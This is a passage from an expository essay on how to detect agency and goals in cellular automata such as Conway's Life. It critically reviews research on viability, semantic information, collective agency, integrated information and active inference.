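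From this network they recover the glider's shape, its reactions to debris, and then its limits of survival. They have to include a second ring of 32 cells because the glider moves into cells that this ring affects. Of the settings with a glider in the middle, about 183 trillion preserve it for another tick and about 144 quadrillion destroy it, so it survives in roughly 0.13 per cent.

No one had to choose a lethal level for any variable, but Beer and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on a glider's survival still depend partly on the observer, since they count any disruption of its organisation as death. The limits would be different if a glider that broke up and immediately re-formed counted as having survived.

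### Information that helps a system persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, also treat self-maintenance as an intrinsic goal, because neither a scientist nor the system's evolutionary history has to assign it. They use it to distinguish information that matters to a system from mere correlation. They test for this by scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings and checking whether the system becomes less likely to persist.

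Let X be the system and Y its environment, with starting states drawn from a joint distribution p(x₀, y₀). A viability function V measures the extent to which the system still exists at a later time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's main choice is negative entropy:

V = −H(X<sub>τ</sub>).

The reasoning is that a system with high entropy is spread over many states, so it can't have a high probability of being in the small set of states where it is intact. Scrambling replaces p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀)p(y₀), which preserves the range of systems and environments but pairs them at random. The value of the information is the viability lost:

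ΔV = V<sub>actual</sub> − V<sub>scrambled</sub> = H<sub>scrambled</sub>(X<sub>τ</sub>) − H<sub>actual</sub>(X<sub>τ</sub>).

If we swap rocks between fields, they last just as long, so the information a rock carries about its surroundings has almost no value in helping it last. The same is true of hurricanes moved to other patches of warm ocean. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if we move it to another forest, because its memory no longer matches the hiding places.

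Suppose one coin toss puts food on the left or the right, and a second toss makes the food red or blue. A forager has a correct record of both results and goes to the recorded side. It ends up in a single intact state if it finds food, and otherwise breaks down into one of eight equally likely states.

With the correct record, the final entropy is zero. After scrambling, the forager finds food half the time and the final entropy is 2.5 bits, so the information adds 2.5 bits of viability. The forager needs only the information about the side, since scrambling the colour doesn't reduce its viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the amount of semantic information as the smallest amount of correlation that preserves the actual viability, which is 1 bit here. The forager shares 2 bits with its surroundings, so its "semantic efficiency" is one half.

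Information can also be harmful. A forager that always goes to the side opposite the recorded one always breaks down, which gives an entropy of 3 bits. Scrambling would lower the entropy to 2.5 bits, so the forager's information has a value of −0.5 bits.

This works less well in Life, where a pattern that breaks down often leaves nothing behind. Suppose a breakdown always leaves the same empty cells:

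| Forager | What a breakdown leaves | Actual entropy | Scrambled entropy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the recorded side | Any of eight states | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Goes to the other side | Any of eight states | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Goes to the recorded side | Empty cells | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to the other side | Empty cells | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the information leads the forager to certain death but still has a positive value, because certain death has no entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other viability functions, and using the probability that the forager is intact would solve the problem. But then someone has to specify which states count as intact, so the goal again comes from outside.

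Their definition also leaves the researcher to choose the boundary of the system, the timescale and the starting distribution. They suggest searching for the choices that maximise semantic information, which might locate agents automatically. In a grid that starts from independent coin tosses, this search would find nothing at the first tick, because no pattern yet shares any information with its surroundings. They therefore define a second measure, for information that a system acquires while running and uses to persist. This measure is closer to what we mean by observation, and an agent in such a grid would have to score above zero on it.

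### How much a pattern determines its own next state

In *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024) look for a precursor of agency in the balance of influence between a system and its surroundings. They describe an agent as partly decoupled from its surroundings, in that the same surroundings could lead to different results depending on the agent's own state. They call this under-determination "latent agency" and try to measure it in Life.

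The analysis starts with a single cell in the Game of Life, whose eight neighbours have 256 possible settings. Whatever the cell's present state, it will be on at the next tick in the 56 settings where exactly three neighbours are on, and off in 172 others. In the remaining 28, exactly two neighbours are on and the cell keeps its present state. If the cell is equally likely to be on or off, its next state has an entropy of 1 bit given any of these 28 settings, and zero given any other.

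Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands then tried every setting of the cells around several small patterns, including the block, the glider's two shapes and the blinker, a row of three cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical. They compared two entropies for each change from one pattern to another. The first measures how uncertain the next pattern is given only the present pattern. The second measures how much the result could vary if different patterns were placed in the same surroundings. In their view, conditions are best for agency when the first entropy is low and the second is high, so that a system has many options but strongly favours a few.

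Life's patterns mostly show the opposite. For one of the glider's two normal changes of shape, alternatives made up only 32 of 32,800 cases, which gives an entropy of about 0.01 bits. The second entropy exceeded the first for only one change, from an L-shaped pattern to a blinker. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands say that "the possibility of choosing seems to exist" there, though they don't claim that the L-shape chooses to become a blinker.

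I think that goes too far. The entropy comes from imagining a different pattern in the same place, but the pattern that is there has only one possible successor. For a single cell, the supposed freedom is that it keeps its state when exactly two neighbours are on. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands acknowledge that Life's dynamics may be too restrictive for their purpose. They are also unsure about preferring a low first entropy, since a more complex system might make better use of a wide range of responses.

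### Laws that the base level does not fix

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue that, beyond a balance of influence, an agent must follow higher-level laws that the laws of its parts don't determine. Without such laws, they say, we can describe what happens in the system but can't identify anything that initiates an act.

Their argument starts from supervenience, the relation in which a higher-level property can't change unless something at the lower level changes too. Every coarse-graining has this relation to its cells. Let x<sub>t</sub> be the lower-level state and X<sub>t</sub> = b(x<sub>t</sub>) the higher-level property. We might try to give X some influence by writing it into the lower-level law:

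x<sub>t+1</sub> = p(x<sub>t</sub>, X<sub>t</sub>).

But X<sub>t</sub> is just b(x<sub>t</sub>), so substituting it gives a law that contains only x. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the lower-level process without affecting it.

Ohmura and colleagues solve this by adding an index sequence c, a list of symbols that specifies an equation the higher-level properties should satisfy. In one of their examples, X and Y are neural networks and the equation is XY = YX, meaning that the order of application makes no difference. The lower level adjusts itself to reduce the gap between the two sides. The sequence follows its own law, c<sub>T+1</sub> = P(c<sub>T</sub>, w<sub>T</sub>), where w stands for other variables outside x. Since c isn't a function of x, it can change while x stays the same, which gives x a new target. They identify the law P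 with the "I" that initiates an act.

We can test this on a deterministic system of three cells. Cells a and b are the lower level, and cell c specifies a relation between them. At each tick, a stays the same, and b becomes equal to a if c is on or opposite to a if c is off. Meanwhile, c switches between on and off. Suppose a and b are both on:

| a, b and c now | a, b and c at the next tick |
|---|---|
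| On, on, on | On, on, off |
| On, on, off | On, off, on |

The states of a and b don't determine b's next state, and c's next state doesn't depend on either of them. In that sense, c is independent of the level it controls. But c is also a cell, and one fixed rule gives each of the three cells' eight joint states exactly one successor.

The same applies to any index sequence inside Life. If the sequence is stored in the grid, it is a function of the grid's state, and we can derive its law from Conway's rule. The substitution that made X redundant then also works for c, as long as x includes every cell. If the sequence is stored anywhere else, the grid isn't following Conway's rule alone. In a deterministic automaton, the rule and the starting state determine everything, so the whole base level determines any higher-level law.

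Ohmura and colleagues say that their model respects physical laws and that engineers could build it, so they probably intend the weaker claim that a controller can be independent of the part it controls. This can be true in Life, but it can also be true of a heating system with a timer that changes the target temperature difference between two rooms. They concede that it isn't yet clear how a system would generate "meaningful" goals internally.

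Their proposal is more useful as a guide to what to look for. They object that theories based on the intentional stance predict behaviour without explaining what causes it. A stored symbol that determines which error the rest of the system corrects would be part of that cause. In a cellular automaton, we could find the symbol, change it and see whether the system's target changed. This holds even if the automaton's local rule fully determines what the symbol does.

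### Is persistence a goal?

The most serious difficulty for all these theories is that many things persist without seeming to want anything. A block in an empty grid lasts for ever. It also does better than the glider on the same test. If we treat the 12 off cells around the block as its border, the 20 cells just outside that border have 1,048,576 possible settings. The block and its border are intact one tick later in 15,125 of these, or 1.44 per cent, compared with 0.43 per cent for the wedge and 0.13 per cent for the rocket. If we require only the block's four on cells to stay on, it survives the first tick in every setting, because no cell outside the border touches them.

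The block is also self-producing in much the same sense as the glider, since each of its on cells stays on because of the other three. Stationary patterns also outlast gliders. In Beer's simulations of random 100 by 100 grids, the number of gliders usually peaked after about 60 ticks and then fell towards zero over several thousand ticks, while about 2.9 per cent of all cells remained on. If persistence were the goal, a block would achieve it better than a glider, and we would have to explain why we chose that goal for either.

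One reply is that self-maintenance matters only for things that are precarious. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and use a glider to illustrate each. Roughly, the whole system can disintegrate, the processes that make it up can stop, and it may depend on a supply of energy. This reply excludes some awkward cases, such as a cell that can never change, which scored well on some measures of individuality but has nothing to maintain. But a block, like a glider, can lose its organisation when something hits it, and neither needs fuel under Conway's rule. Precariousness therefore doesn't separate a block from a glider in Life, although it may separate a bacterium from a rock.

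A better reply is to require active regulation. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed adding "adaptivity" to autopoiesis. When an adaptive system drifts towards the limits of its viability, it changes its relation to its surroundings in a way that tends to keep it within those limits. This excludes the block, because it can restore a missing cell but can't avoid a collision.

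It probably excludes the glider too. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* argues that no separate adaptive process is necessary, because each disturbance that a glider survives changes its shape and therefore which disturbances it can survive next. That is true, but the change could just as easily leave the glider more vulnerable. In tests on an otherwise empty grid, every glider that survived beyond the second tick had returned to its normal cycle by that tick. These gliders lasted because nothing disturbed them again, and there is no sign that they avoided danger.

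López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also reject persistence as a sufficient condition, since a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all keep to a stable state. They separate four conditions that other theories often merge:

- Autonomy means that a system regenerates the constraints that make it up, while matter and energy pass through it.
- Goal-directedness means that its activity favours its own continued viability.
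- Agency means that it also anticipates, adjusting its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures.
- Open-endedness means that it can rebuild the variables, sensors, means of action and norms that define its future viability.

By these definitions, something can be autonomous or goal-directed without being an agent. The glider at most resembles an autonomous system, since it rebuilds its own pattern but doesn't take in or use up material. The Lenia patterns that survived obstacles are better candidates for goal-directedness, but they responded only after an obstacle had deformed them, and López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation. With these distinctions, we can identify what a pattern lacks, which we can't do with a single measure of persistence. López-Díaz and Gershenson have not yet turned the distinctions into a calculation that we could run on a grid.

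In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands raise a philosophical objection to active regulation by asking how a simple organism could evaluate its own condition. If the evaluation is just another physical change in the organism, it seems to need a further evaluation to give it meaning, and so on without end. If blind mechanisms are enough, it is unclear what the word "evaluation" adds. They also describe a stricter version of autopoietic theory in which the directedness of living things is the observer's illusion, as when we say a virus is looking for a host.

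To find agents in a grid, we can accept that the mechanism is blind. A pattern that detects approaching debris and moves out of the way would be regulating itself, even if the debris meant nothing to it. We could confirm this by disabling the detector and counting how many more of the patterns died. Extra deaths would be good evidence that the pattern works towards persisting and doesn't merely happen to persist.

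An agent's goal need not be its own persistence. A machine could clear a patch of ash, draw a smiley face and then take itself apart, and we would still have good reason to say that it was aiming at the face. Even when something does maintain itself, we have to decide what counts as the individual. When Life's 0E0P metacell takes itself apart, for example, this is destruction if the individual is the metacell, but part of normal operation if the individual is the larger pattern that the metacells form.

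## When many parts count as one agent

Any agent in Life would be a meta-agent, a higher-level agent whose parts, the cells, each follow their own copy of the local rule. People often describe groups as agents, for example when they say that a company is pursuing a new strategy. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for when this is justified. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model, in which the group has a single goal, correctly predicts how it will respond to changes. Their main worry is that several AI systems could together form an agent with goals that none of the systems has individually, but the test applies equally to voters or cells.

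### Mechanisms that can respond

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that produces its value from the values of its direct causes. A mechanised model also treats these mechanisms as variables, so we can change one mechanism and see whether another changes in response.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse aims left or right and ends up on the side it aimed for three times in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Aiming right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and aiming left with probability 0.30. If we start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that has learned about the change will aim left. It will also aim left if the cheese is still mostly on the right but it has learned that the ice is now so slippery that it usually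 slides the wrong way.

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change how they choose if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't an agent either, because if we rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

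The same reasoning applies to patterns in a grid. An eater doesn't move if gliders start arriving along another path, but a hobbyist who wanted to stop them would put the eater somewhere else. Similarly, the evolved density-classifying rules would count as agents only together with the genetic algorithm, which would have kept different rules if it had scored them on something else.

Jørgensen and colleagues state a condition for a single mechanism. Let s be the mechanism behind a decision, and let c be the settings of all the other mechanisms. The mechanism is an agent with utility function U if

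s(c) is one of the choices of s that maximise E[U | s, c], for every c,

where E is the average outcome. This is the "best response" version, and the framework allows other notions of rationality.

If the utility U is constant, every mechanism meets the condition. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its decision depends on its inputs in different ways for at least two settings of c. A mouse that always aims to the right, whatever we do with the cheese, fails this test. But a mechanism that changes for any reason can pass with a constant utility, so we still have to check that the utility makes the behaviour predictable.

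MacDermott and colleagues object that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in a model of a mouse only when the model includes mechanism variables, even though a model without them describes essentially the same system, and that the algorithm assumes some of the variables are utilities. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the second problem by defining utility as a function of ordinary variables, but they still need the mechanism variables.

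### Two levels that agree under intervention

To compare a detailed model with a simpler one, we need two maps. The first, τ, turns detailed values into higher-level values, just as a coarse-graining turns cells into labels. The second, ω, turns changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the higher-level ones. If V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the higher-level ones, the simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one when

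P(τ(V) after intervention y) = P(V* after intervention ω(y))

for every intervention y that ω covers, including the case of no intervention. If the detailed model has several stable solutions, the simpler model must have the same ones. The abstraction is strong if every possible setting of the higher-level mechanisms corresponds to at least one intervention below.

This condition resembles the commutation condition for automata, with interventions added. Changing the parts and then summarising the result must give the same result as translating the change and applying it to the summary. It is more demanding than closure, which concerns prediction under fixed rules. A collective agent is a non-trivial agent in a valid abstraction of the group.

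### An actor and its critic

Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards. The critic rates the available actions and tries to make its ratings match the rewards that follow. The actor takes the action with the highest rating. Neither part tries to maximise reward, since the critic succeeds whenever its predictions are accurate, even if the reward is low, and the actor follows only the ratings. Yet the system as a whole seems to pursue reward, and Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser model could treat it as a single agent pursuing reward.

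Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this works in a case with two actions and two states. Let s<sub>a</sub> be the probability that action a leads to state 1, and let r<sub>0</sub> and r<sub>1</sub> be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic's rating of action a is

q<sub>a</sub> = (1 − s<sub>a</sub>) r<sub>0</sub> + s<sub>a</sub> r<sub>1</sub>.

Suppose that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 with probability 0.9. Here is what happens if we exchange the rewards:

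| Chance of reward in states 0 and 1 | Ratings of actions 0 and 1 | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.20 and 0.55 | Action 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.50 and 0.15 | Action 0 |

If we swapped the rewards but held the ratings fixed, the actor would still take action 1. The actor therefore responds to reward only through the critic. The higher-level model leaves out the critic and makes the action depend directly on s and r. It makes the same choice as the detailed model for all values of s and r, and that choice always has the highest expected reward. The higher-level model is therefore a strong abstraction, and it contains a single agent whose utility is the reward.

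The proof relies on the critic rating both actions correctly, but the critic's goal doesn't ensure this, because the critic's error depends only on its rating of the action the actor takes. Suppose, in the first row of the table, that the critic rates action 0 correctly at 0.20 but wrongly rates action 1 at zero. The actor takes action 0, the critic's prediction is accurate, and neither part can do better by changing on its own. But action 1 would have earned 0.55. The two parts amount to a reward-maximising agent only if something keeps the ratings of untried actions accurate, such as having the actor occasionally try a random action.

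### When a shared goal isn't enough

Even parts with the same utility may fail to form one agent. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two parts each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ.

A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But if both parts choose 0, either would lose its point by switching alone, so they can keep choosing 0 indefinitely. The detailed model has two stable solutions and the single-agent model has only one, so the single-agent model is not an abstraction of the detailed one. The local majority vote in density classification gets stuck on short runs of cells in a similar way.

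If each part instead chooses as though the other will respond to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair counts as one agent. So whether parts form an agent can depend on how they reason as well as on what they want. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm makes the opposite mistake when a human and a robot share one utility, by assigning all their decisions to a single agent.

### Five countries that vote on pollution

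Most groups will fit a single-agent model only approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues test this in a simulation of five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country should pollute. If country c pollutes by q<sub>c</sub> and the world total is Q, citizen i of that country has the utility

a<sub>i</sub>q<sub>c</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>q<sub>c</sub>² − d<sub>i</sub>Q².

The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues lower the values of a by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculate the new equilibrium, in which no citizen can gain by voting differently.

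The higher-level model has five players instead of 1,000. It assumes that each country has a utility of the same form, A<sub>c</sub>q<sub>c</sub> − B<sub>c</sub>q<sub>c</sub>² − D<sub>c</sub>Q², which implies

q<sub>c</sub> = α<sub>c</sub>/2 − δ<sub>c</sub>Q, where α<sub>c</sub> = A<sub>c</sub>/B<sub>c</sub> and δ<sub>c</sub> = D<sub>c</sub>/B<sub>c</sub>.

They estimated δ for each country from runs in which only foreign citizens' preferences had changed. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to turn the citizens' individual changes into five values of α, and tested it on 500 more. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the change. These are the mean absolute errors, added up over the five countries:

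| Voting system | Countries as agents | Baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves system, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make honest reporting worthwhile. The country then chooses the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. This total has the same form as one citizen's utility, so we know without a simulation that each country is exactly an agent. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the fitting.

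The median vote is the more interesting case, because nothing in the system guarantees that the countries will behave like agents. But the low error is weaker evidence than it looks. For any pollution levels and any estimate of δ, we can rearrange the formula to get

α<sub>c</sub> = 2(q<sub>c</sub> + δ<sub>c</sub>Q),

which makes the model's prediction exactly right. The network could therefore fit any voting system whose outcome depends predictably on the citizens' preferences, whether or not the countries had stable goals. A stricter test would require a country's α to stay the same when only foreigners change their preferences. It would also help to compare the model with a network that predicts pollution directly, just as we have to compare a goal with a simple routine before we can say that a glider has one.

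In each country, the system picks one citizen, the random dictator, to decide the country's pollution. Once the dictators are picked, every country is a perfect agent, because it has exactly its dictator's utility. The model does badly because the citizens' preferences don't determine who the dictator will be, so it fails to predict which goal each country will have, but this doesn't mean that the countries lack goals.

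Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, not a realistic model. The simulation takes the division into countries as given. The same method could test other groupings, but it would need a separate rule for choosing among them.

### Parts that never change their rules

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a theorem that can rule out collective agents. It applies to a higher-level decision in a strong abstraction when two conditions hold:

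- The lower-level mechanisms behind the decision are independent, meaning that they stay the same however we change the other mechanisms.
- The map from the decision's lower-level inputs to its higher-level inputs loses nothing, so no two lower-level settings become the same higher-level one.

The decision is then at most a trivial agent, because the parts always respond to the same inputs in the same way and the higher level preserves every difference between inputs. The higher-level decision therefore also responds to its inputs in a fixed way and can't adapt when its actions start to have different effects.

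Jørgensen and colleagues don't discuss cellular automata, but we can apply the theorem to Life. Each cell follows Conway's rule, and giving one cell a different rule wouldn't change the rule the others follow, so the mechanisms are independent. But a coarse-graining merges states, so in general the second condition fails. The theorem therefore leaves open whether Life's cells can form an agent.

Rule 90, which turns a cell on when exactly one of its two neighbours is on, provides an example of what can happen in this gap. Suppose all the cells start off except possibly the middle one. In the last column, we also overwrite the cell to the right of the middle at tick 1:

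```
          Middle starts off   Middle starts on   Right cell overwritten

Tick 0       . . . . .           . . # . .            . . # . .
Tick 1       . . . . .           . # . # .            . # . . .
Tick 2       . . . . .           # . . . #            # . # . .
```

We can treat the right-hand cell at tick 1 as a decision, with the goal that the middle cell is off at tick 2. To achieve this, the right-hand cell has to match the middle cell's starting state, and under Rule 90 it always does. If our higher-level model contains only the decision and the outcome, the middle cell's starting state becomes part of the mechanism that links them. When we change that mechanism, the decision changes too, and it is always the best response. By the definitions above, the right-hand cell is a non-trivial agent that keeps the middle cell off.

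If we add the starting cell to the model as an input to the decision, the model no longer contains an agent. The right-hand cell then copies its input, whatever we do to the rest of the system. The proof of the theorem requires the higher-level inputs to cover everything the parts respond to, and our original model left out the starting cell.

Kenton and colleagues describe the same kind of dependence in their method. If a model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, their algorithm labels the effects as decisions. They conclude that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables, and that the level of coarse-graining may determine whether their method finds any agents.

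Not all such agents should be dismissed as artefacts of a missing input. The laws that govern a mouse's neurons don't change when the mouse learns where the cheese is. Only the state of its brain changes, and we see this as a new way of choosing only because our description of the mouse leaves out its neurons. An agent built from Life cells would have to adapt in the same way. A mouse can adapt to many changes and holds its memory inside itself, whereas the right-hand cell copies a single bit from the neighbouring cell. The formal definition doesn't require an agent to adapt to many changes or to have internal memory.

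### Causes of an action at the higher level

An agent should also cause its own actions. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) argue that some of these causes exist only at the higher level. They use integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. Its main quantity, Φ, measures how much the constraints a system places on itself depend on the system being whole. To calculate Φ, we disable the connections from one part of the system to the rest, repeat this for every way of dividing the system in two, and keep the cut that makes the least difference. If the system can be divided so that influence runs only one way between the two parts, Φ is zero.

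Their example is a simulated agent that moves left or right under falling blocks. It has to catch blocks 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those 4 or 5 units wide, and it succeeds 97.7 per cent of the time. Its controller is a network of seven elements (two sensors, three inner elements and two motors) from an earlier evolutionary search. Albantakis and colleagues rebuilt each motor and inner element out of 10 to 17 logic gates, for a total of 72 components including the sensors. The network ticks once every four ticks of the gates, when each element takes the state of its output gate.

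For the 43 gates in the three inner elements, the least damaging cut gives Φ = 0.032. The same cut does more damage when we treat each of the three elements as a single unit, because it weakens the influence of several elements at once. Φ is therefore higher at that level, and Albantakis and colleagues call the higher-level system more autonomous than its gates. But they built the grouping in advance, and the system was too large for them to check whether another grouping gives an even higher Φ.

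They then looked for the cause of one move to the left, which happens when the left motor is on and the right motor is off. Both output gates are AND gates, which turn on only if both their inputs are on. The left gate was on, so both its inputs must have been on. The probability of that was 1/4 beforehand, so this cause has a strength of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The right gate was off because one of its inputs was off. Knowing that the gate is off raises the probability that this input was off from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives this cause a strength of about 0.42 bits. The two gates share no inputs, so at the gate level there is a cause for each motor's state but none for the combination.

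At the higher level, the combination does have its own cause, which is the joint state of one sensor and two inner elements. This cause has a strength of 0.35 bits beyond the separate causes. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that only the higher level explains why the agent moved left. They accept that the gates are enough to predict every move, but distinguish predicting an event from explaining what caused it.

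This conclusion is open to doubt, because the two levels use steps of different lengths. One tick of the network lasts four ticks of the gates, and over that time both motors depend on the same inner element. The joint cause may therefore come partly from looking further back in time. Also, someone who thinks two separate causes fully explain the move won't see anything missing at the gate level.

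Another result is more useful for finding agents. When Albantakis and colleagues traced the causes of the move back through the gates, the elements' output gates stood out every four ticks, because so many causal paths passed through them. Analysing the gates alone can therefore suggest which groups and which timescale to try. We could search a cellular automaton for similar bottlenecks without first deciding what any pattern is for.

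None of these calculations involves a goal. The designers defined the task, and evolution selected a network that performed it. A network with the same wiring and states would have the same Φ even if its moves made it miss every block. Integrated information may help us identify which parts act as one agent, but we would need another method to identify that agent's goal.

### Groups that infer

A different line of work describes groups as agents that form beliefs and act on them. Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, applies this description to golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. In the model, each fish swims faster where there is more light, stays close to its neighbours and lines up with them. No fish can tell which way the water gets darker, but the school can find moving patches of shade and follow them.

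If two neighbouring fish swim at different speeds, the slower one is probably in darker water, so comparing their speeds indicates how darkness changes along the line between them. A third fish off that line indicates how it changes in another direction. Heins combines such comparisons into a posterior, a probability distribution over the darkness gradient's direction and steepness, and proposes that the school's movements carry out this inference.

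In simulations with 4 to 256 fish, Heins compared the inferred direction with the true one on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means a right angle. At the centre of the school, the average was 0.97 with 64 fish but only 0.54 with 256, since the gradient can vary widely across a large school. The estimates also became overconfident. With 128 fish, the squared error was about three times what the posterior implied. When Heins shuffled the speeds of nearby fish, accuracy fell almost to zero, so the speeds carry the information.

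It is less certain that the school itself makes the inference. Heins's program calculates the posterior from the fish, and Heins chose some of its settings to fit the simulations. The goal is also an input, because the model of action assumes that the school prefers low light. That assumption is reasonable, since the real fish prefer dim water, but it isn't a result of the method.

Heins also cites an earlier result about the Ising model, a network of magnetic spins that influence one another. If we treat each spin as an agent that makes inferences, the network also makes inferences, under a group-level model. The Ising model is closer to a cellular automaton than a school of fish is, and the result suggests that the parts of an inferring group can be extremely simple.

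### Agents inside agents

de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives general conditions under which a group of such agents forms a larger one. The account uses the free energy principle, the theory behind many claims about Markov blankets. It assumes that a system changes continuously under some random noise, that its long-run probabilities are stable, and that it has such a blanket. We can then describe the system as if it acted to stay in its most probable states.

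For several agents to count as one, de Vries requires three further conditions:

1. The agents influence each other only through their blankets and the surroundings they share.
2. Each agent settles much faster than the agents influence one another, so that slower variables can describe the group.
3. The group as a whole has stable long-run probabilities.

The sensory and active variables that interact directly with the outside world then become the group's blanket, and everything that passes between members becomes part of the group's interior.

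In a team of three football-playing robots, for example, the cameras that watch the ball and the legs that kick it belong to the team's blanket. A signal between players that one is about to pass the ball belongs to the team's interior, just as a signal between neurons belongs to a mouse's interior. De Vries offers the team as a sketch and doesn't prove that real robots would meet the conditions.

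Goals appear in this theory in two ways. In the physical description, a system tends to return to its most probable states, so its apparent goal is to stay as it usually is. In de Vries's account of planning, an agent also has a "preference prior", a probability distribution that gives higher probability to the outcomes the agent should bring about. Engineers supply at least the broad preferences for a robot, such as a clean floor if its job is cleaning.

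The three conditions for a group don't mention preferences. A team could meet them if all its players wanted to win, but also if each player wanted to keep the ball. In either case the team would have a blanket and stable habits, and we could describe it as acting to preserve those habits, but we couldn't conclude from this that it was trying to win.

The theory doesn't apply directly to Life, which has discrete states and no noise. If we added a little noise and waited for the probabilities to stabilise, the most probable states might well consist mostly of scattered debris. A description based only on those probabilities would make producing debris look like the grid's goal, whether or not the grid contained any agents.
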